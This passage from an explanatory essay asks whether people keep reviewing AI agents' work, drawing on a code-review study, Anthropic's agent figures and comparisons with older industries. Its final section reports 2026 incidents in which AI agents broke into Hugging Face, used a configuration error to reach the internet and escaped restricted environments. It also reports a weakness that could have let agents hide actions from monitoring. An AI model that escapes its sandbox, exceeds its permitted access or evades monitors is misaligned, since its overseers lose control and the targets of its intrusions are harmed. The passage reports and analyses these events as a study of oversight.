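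*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The older cases suggest a different weakness, since competition sometimes took decades to remove the operator even where a machine was good enough.

Neither Narayanan and Kapoor nor Kulveit and colleagues expect people to go on approving every action. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a reviewer either becomes a "rubber stamp" or loses out to a less safe competitor. They favour audits, monitoring, automatic limits and restricted access instead. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people can oversee AI labour at all once it becomes fast, large and complex enough. The main disagreement is therefore about whether less direct supervision works.

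Critics have also questioned the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical work but says the essay understates its impact. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a forum post, notes that Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI. An executive who did that would be close to a nominal operator. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a simpler reason to expect agents, which is that AI companies are building them because customers want them.

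### Code review at one company

In June 2025 a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

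The company reached its target in the tenth month. To find out how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting it, and subtracted the change among other developers at the company whose use of AI had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

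Review changed more than the target revealed:

| Share of pull requests | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | About 19% | About 84% |

Pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. People did more reviewing in total but covered a smaller share of the code. The figures imply that unreviewed pull requests rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment.

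A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so these figures don't prove that the reviewers had become nominal operators. Planting errors in the changes would test this, but the study didn't do so. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, which is good evidence against a sudden fall in quality but weaker evidence against problems that build up slowly, such as code that nobody understands.

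This was one company with unlimited AI tools and a public target, so He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper limit. The case still shows how human review can shrink without anyone deciding to abolish it. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, and the company began approving some changes automatically.

### Supervising agents at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports an even faster change in its own work. In September, it put the share of its AI R&D work that Claude "leads" at 26%, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The company reported these numbers itself and used its own models to rate the work. The "leads" category covers work under human supervision.

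Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the total working hours of the company's agents passed those of its employees in March 2026, but that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If nothing else changed, removing those waits would cut sessions to a fifth of their length, which is the pressure Gwern described. But research wouldn't necessarily go five times faster, because an idle agent costs little and some of the waiting may only mean that an employee was at lunch.

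The same figures partly support both views. Setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that people will spend more of their work controlling AI. Junior technical hiring fell from 27% to 9%, presumably as a share of technical hires, which fits Kulveit and colleagues' prediction about training. The decline also renews Bainbridge's worry about where the next generation of skilled supervisors will come from.

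METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic between August and October and found that researchers there still used AI models mainly as assistants rather than replacements, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, but thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers cannot check much of this.

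### Comparing agents with the older cases

In the table, "removed" means that AI agents resemble the industries that removed operators, and "kept" means that they resemble those that didn't. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Feature | Software | Finance | Physical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion cost | Removed: agents use existing computers | Removed: most orders are already electronic | Kept: valves, sensors and vehicles need replacing |
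| Speed relative to human review | Removed: agents write faster than people read | Removed in trading, mixed in lending | Kept: many decisions allow minutes or hours |
| Safe state | Mixed: a draft can wait, but a sent message can't be recalled | Mixed: trading can stop, but the positions remain | Mixed: a pump can stop, but a reactor still needs cooling |
| Licensing body | Removed: usually none | Mixed: regulators often require automatic limits | Kept in nuclear power and aviation, weaker in mines |
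| Organised workers | Removed: few unions | Removed: few unions | Mixed: strong in ports, weak in many mines |
| Visible accidents | Removed: most faults stay hidden | Removed: crashes led to automatic safeguards | Kept: disasters led to demands for crews |
| Bounded task | Kept: requests vary widely | Mixed: matching orders is bounded, investing isn't | Removed where the agent has fixed limits |

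Software therefore looks most like the sectors that removed people, and nuclear plants and airliners look least like those sectors. Most of the table's entries for software depend on who controls the work rather than on how good the agents are.

A coding agent costs far less to install than a developer's salary. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on the main coding tool rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer. But while AI raised output by about 44% in code collections created since 2022, the increase in older ones was only 12%, which could be due to chance. Too much else may depend on older code, as it did on AT&T's switchboards, but the newer collections also used more modern technology, which could explain some of the difference.

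Software engineers also have little power to refuse. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, dismissed engineers who wouldn't adopt AI tools, according to He and colleagues. A dock strike works because nobody else can move the cargo, and Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose that kind of leverage once employers can use AI workers instead.

Licensed professions may change more slowly. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, used more than 250 AI models and had 55% more radiologists, according to Prospect. Licensing is at most part of the explanation, because this is only one hospital group and its demand for scans may have grown. In finance, Regulation NMS and kill-switch rules favoured fast machines, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of credit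 decisions.

Agents' work is open-ended, which makes them hard to prove safe. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could expand road testing only as fast as safety allowed. A coding agent can practise on test programs, but nobody would let an agent learn by making mistakes in a working refinery.

A general AI system might also take over the tasks that earlier machines left to people. The automatic telephone switch couldn't look up a number for a confused caller, and an autopilot can't calm a passenger. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI differs from earlier machines because it could compete with people at nearly all mental work, including the new tasks that automation creates. If they are right, the older cases understate how many people AI could replace, because operators often kept their jobs by doing work the machine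 couldn't do.

### Did the incidents of 2026 restore human control?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a growing risk, citing the break-in and early evidence that the company's next model might have critical hacking abilities. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Anthropic said the same month that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

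In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The company then had teams of agents attack its own research systems. The agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began.

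Outside evaluators had a limited role. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, said that an earlier review had found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

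The incidents led to lasting changes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier models now train without live internet access and must pass a safety review before each new stage. The company had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, a costly decision for a business that sells access to its models. People at OpenAI therefore seem to have gained more control over whether a model moves forward, but they did not go back to approving each action. Restricted environments and monitoring do most of that job instead, much as circuit breakers do in trading. He and colleagues' data end in April, before the incidents, so they can't show whether other companies have since reviewed agents' work more closely.

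OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and restart. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, a regulator set the crew size and the owners had to comply. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it. But it calls full safety cases an aspiration, and says they are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because new abilities emerge as models improve.

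The older industries offer little help in predicting whether a barrier will contain an AI agent. A trip valve in a chemical plant fails because of rust, bad wiring or a careless technician, and engineers can estimate how often from past failures. Unlike a valve or an elevator, OpenAI's agents found ways through the barriers around them, so a barrier that has held for a year against one model may fail within a day against the next.
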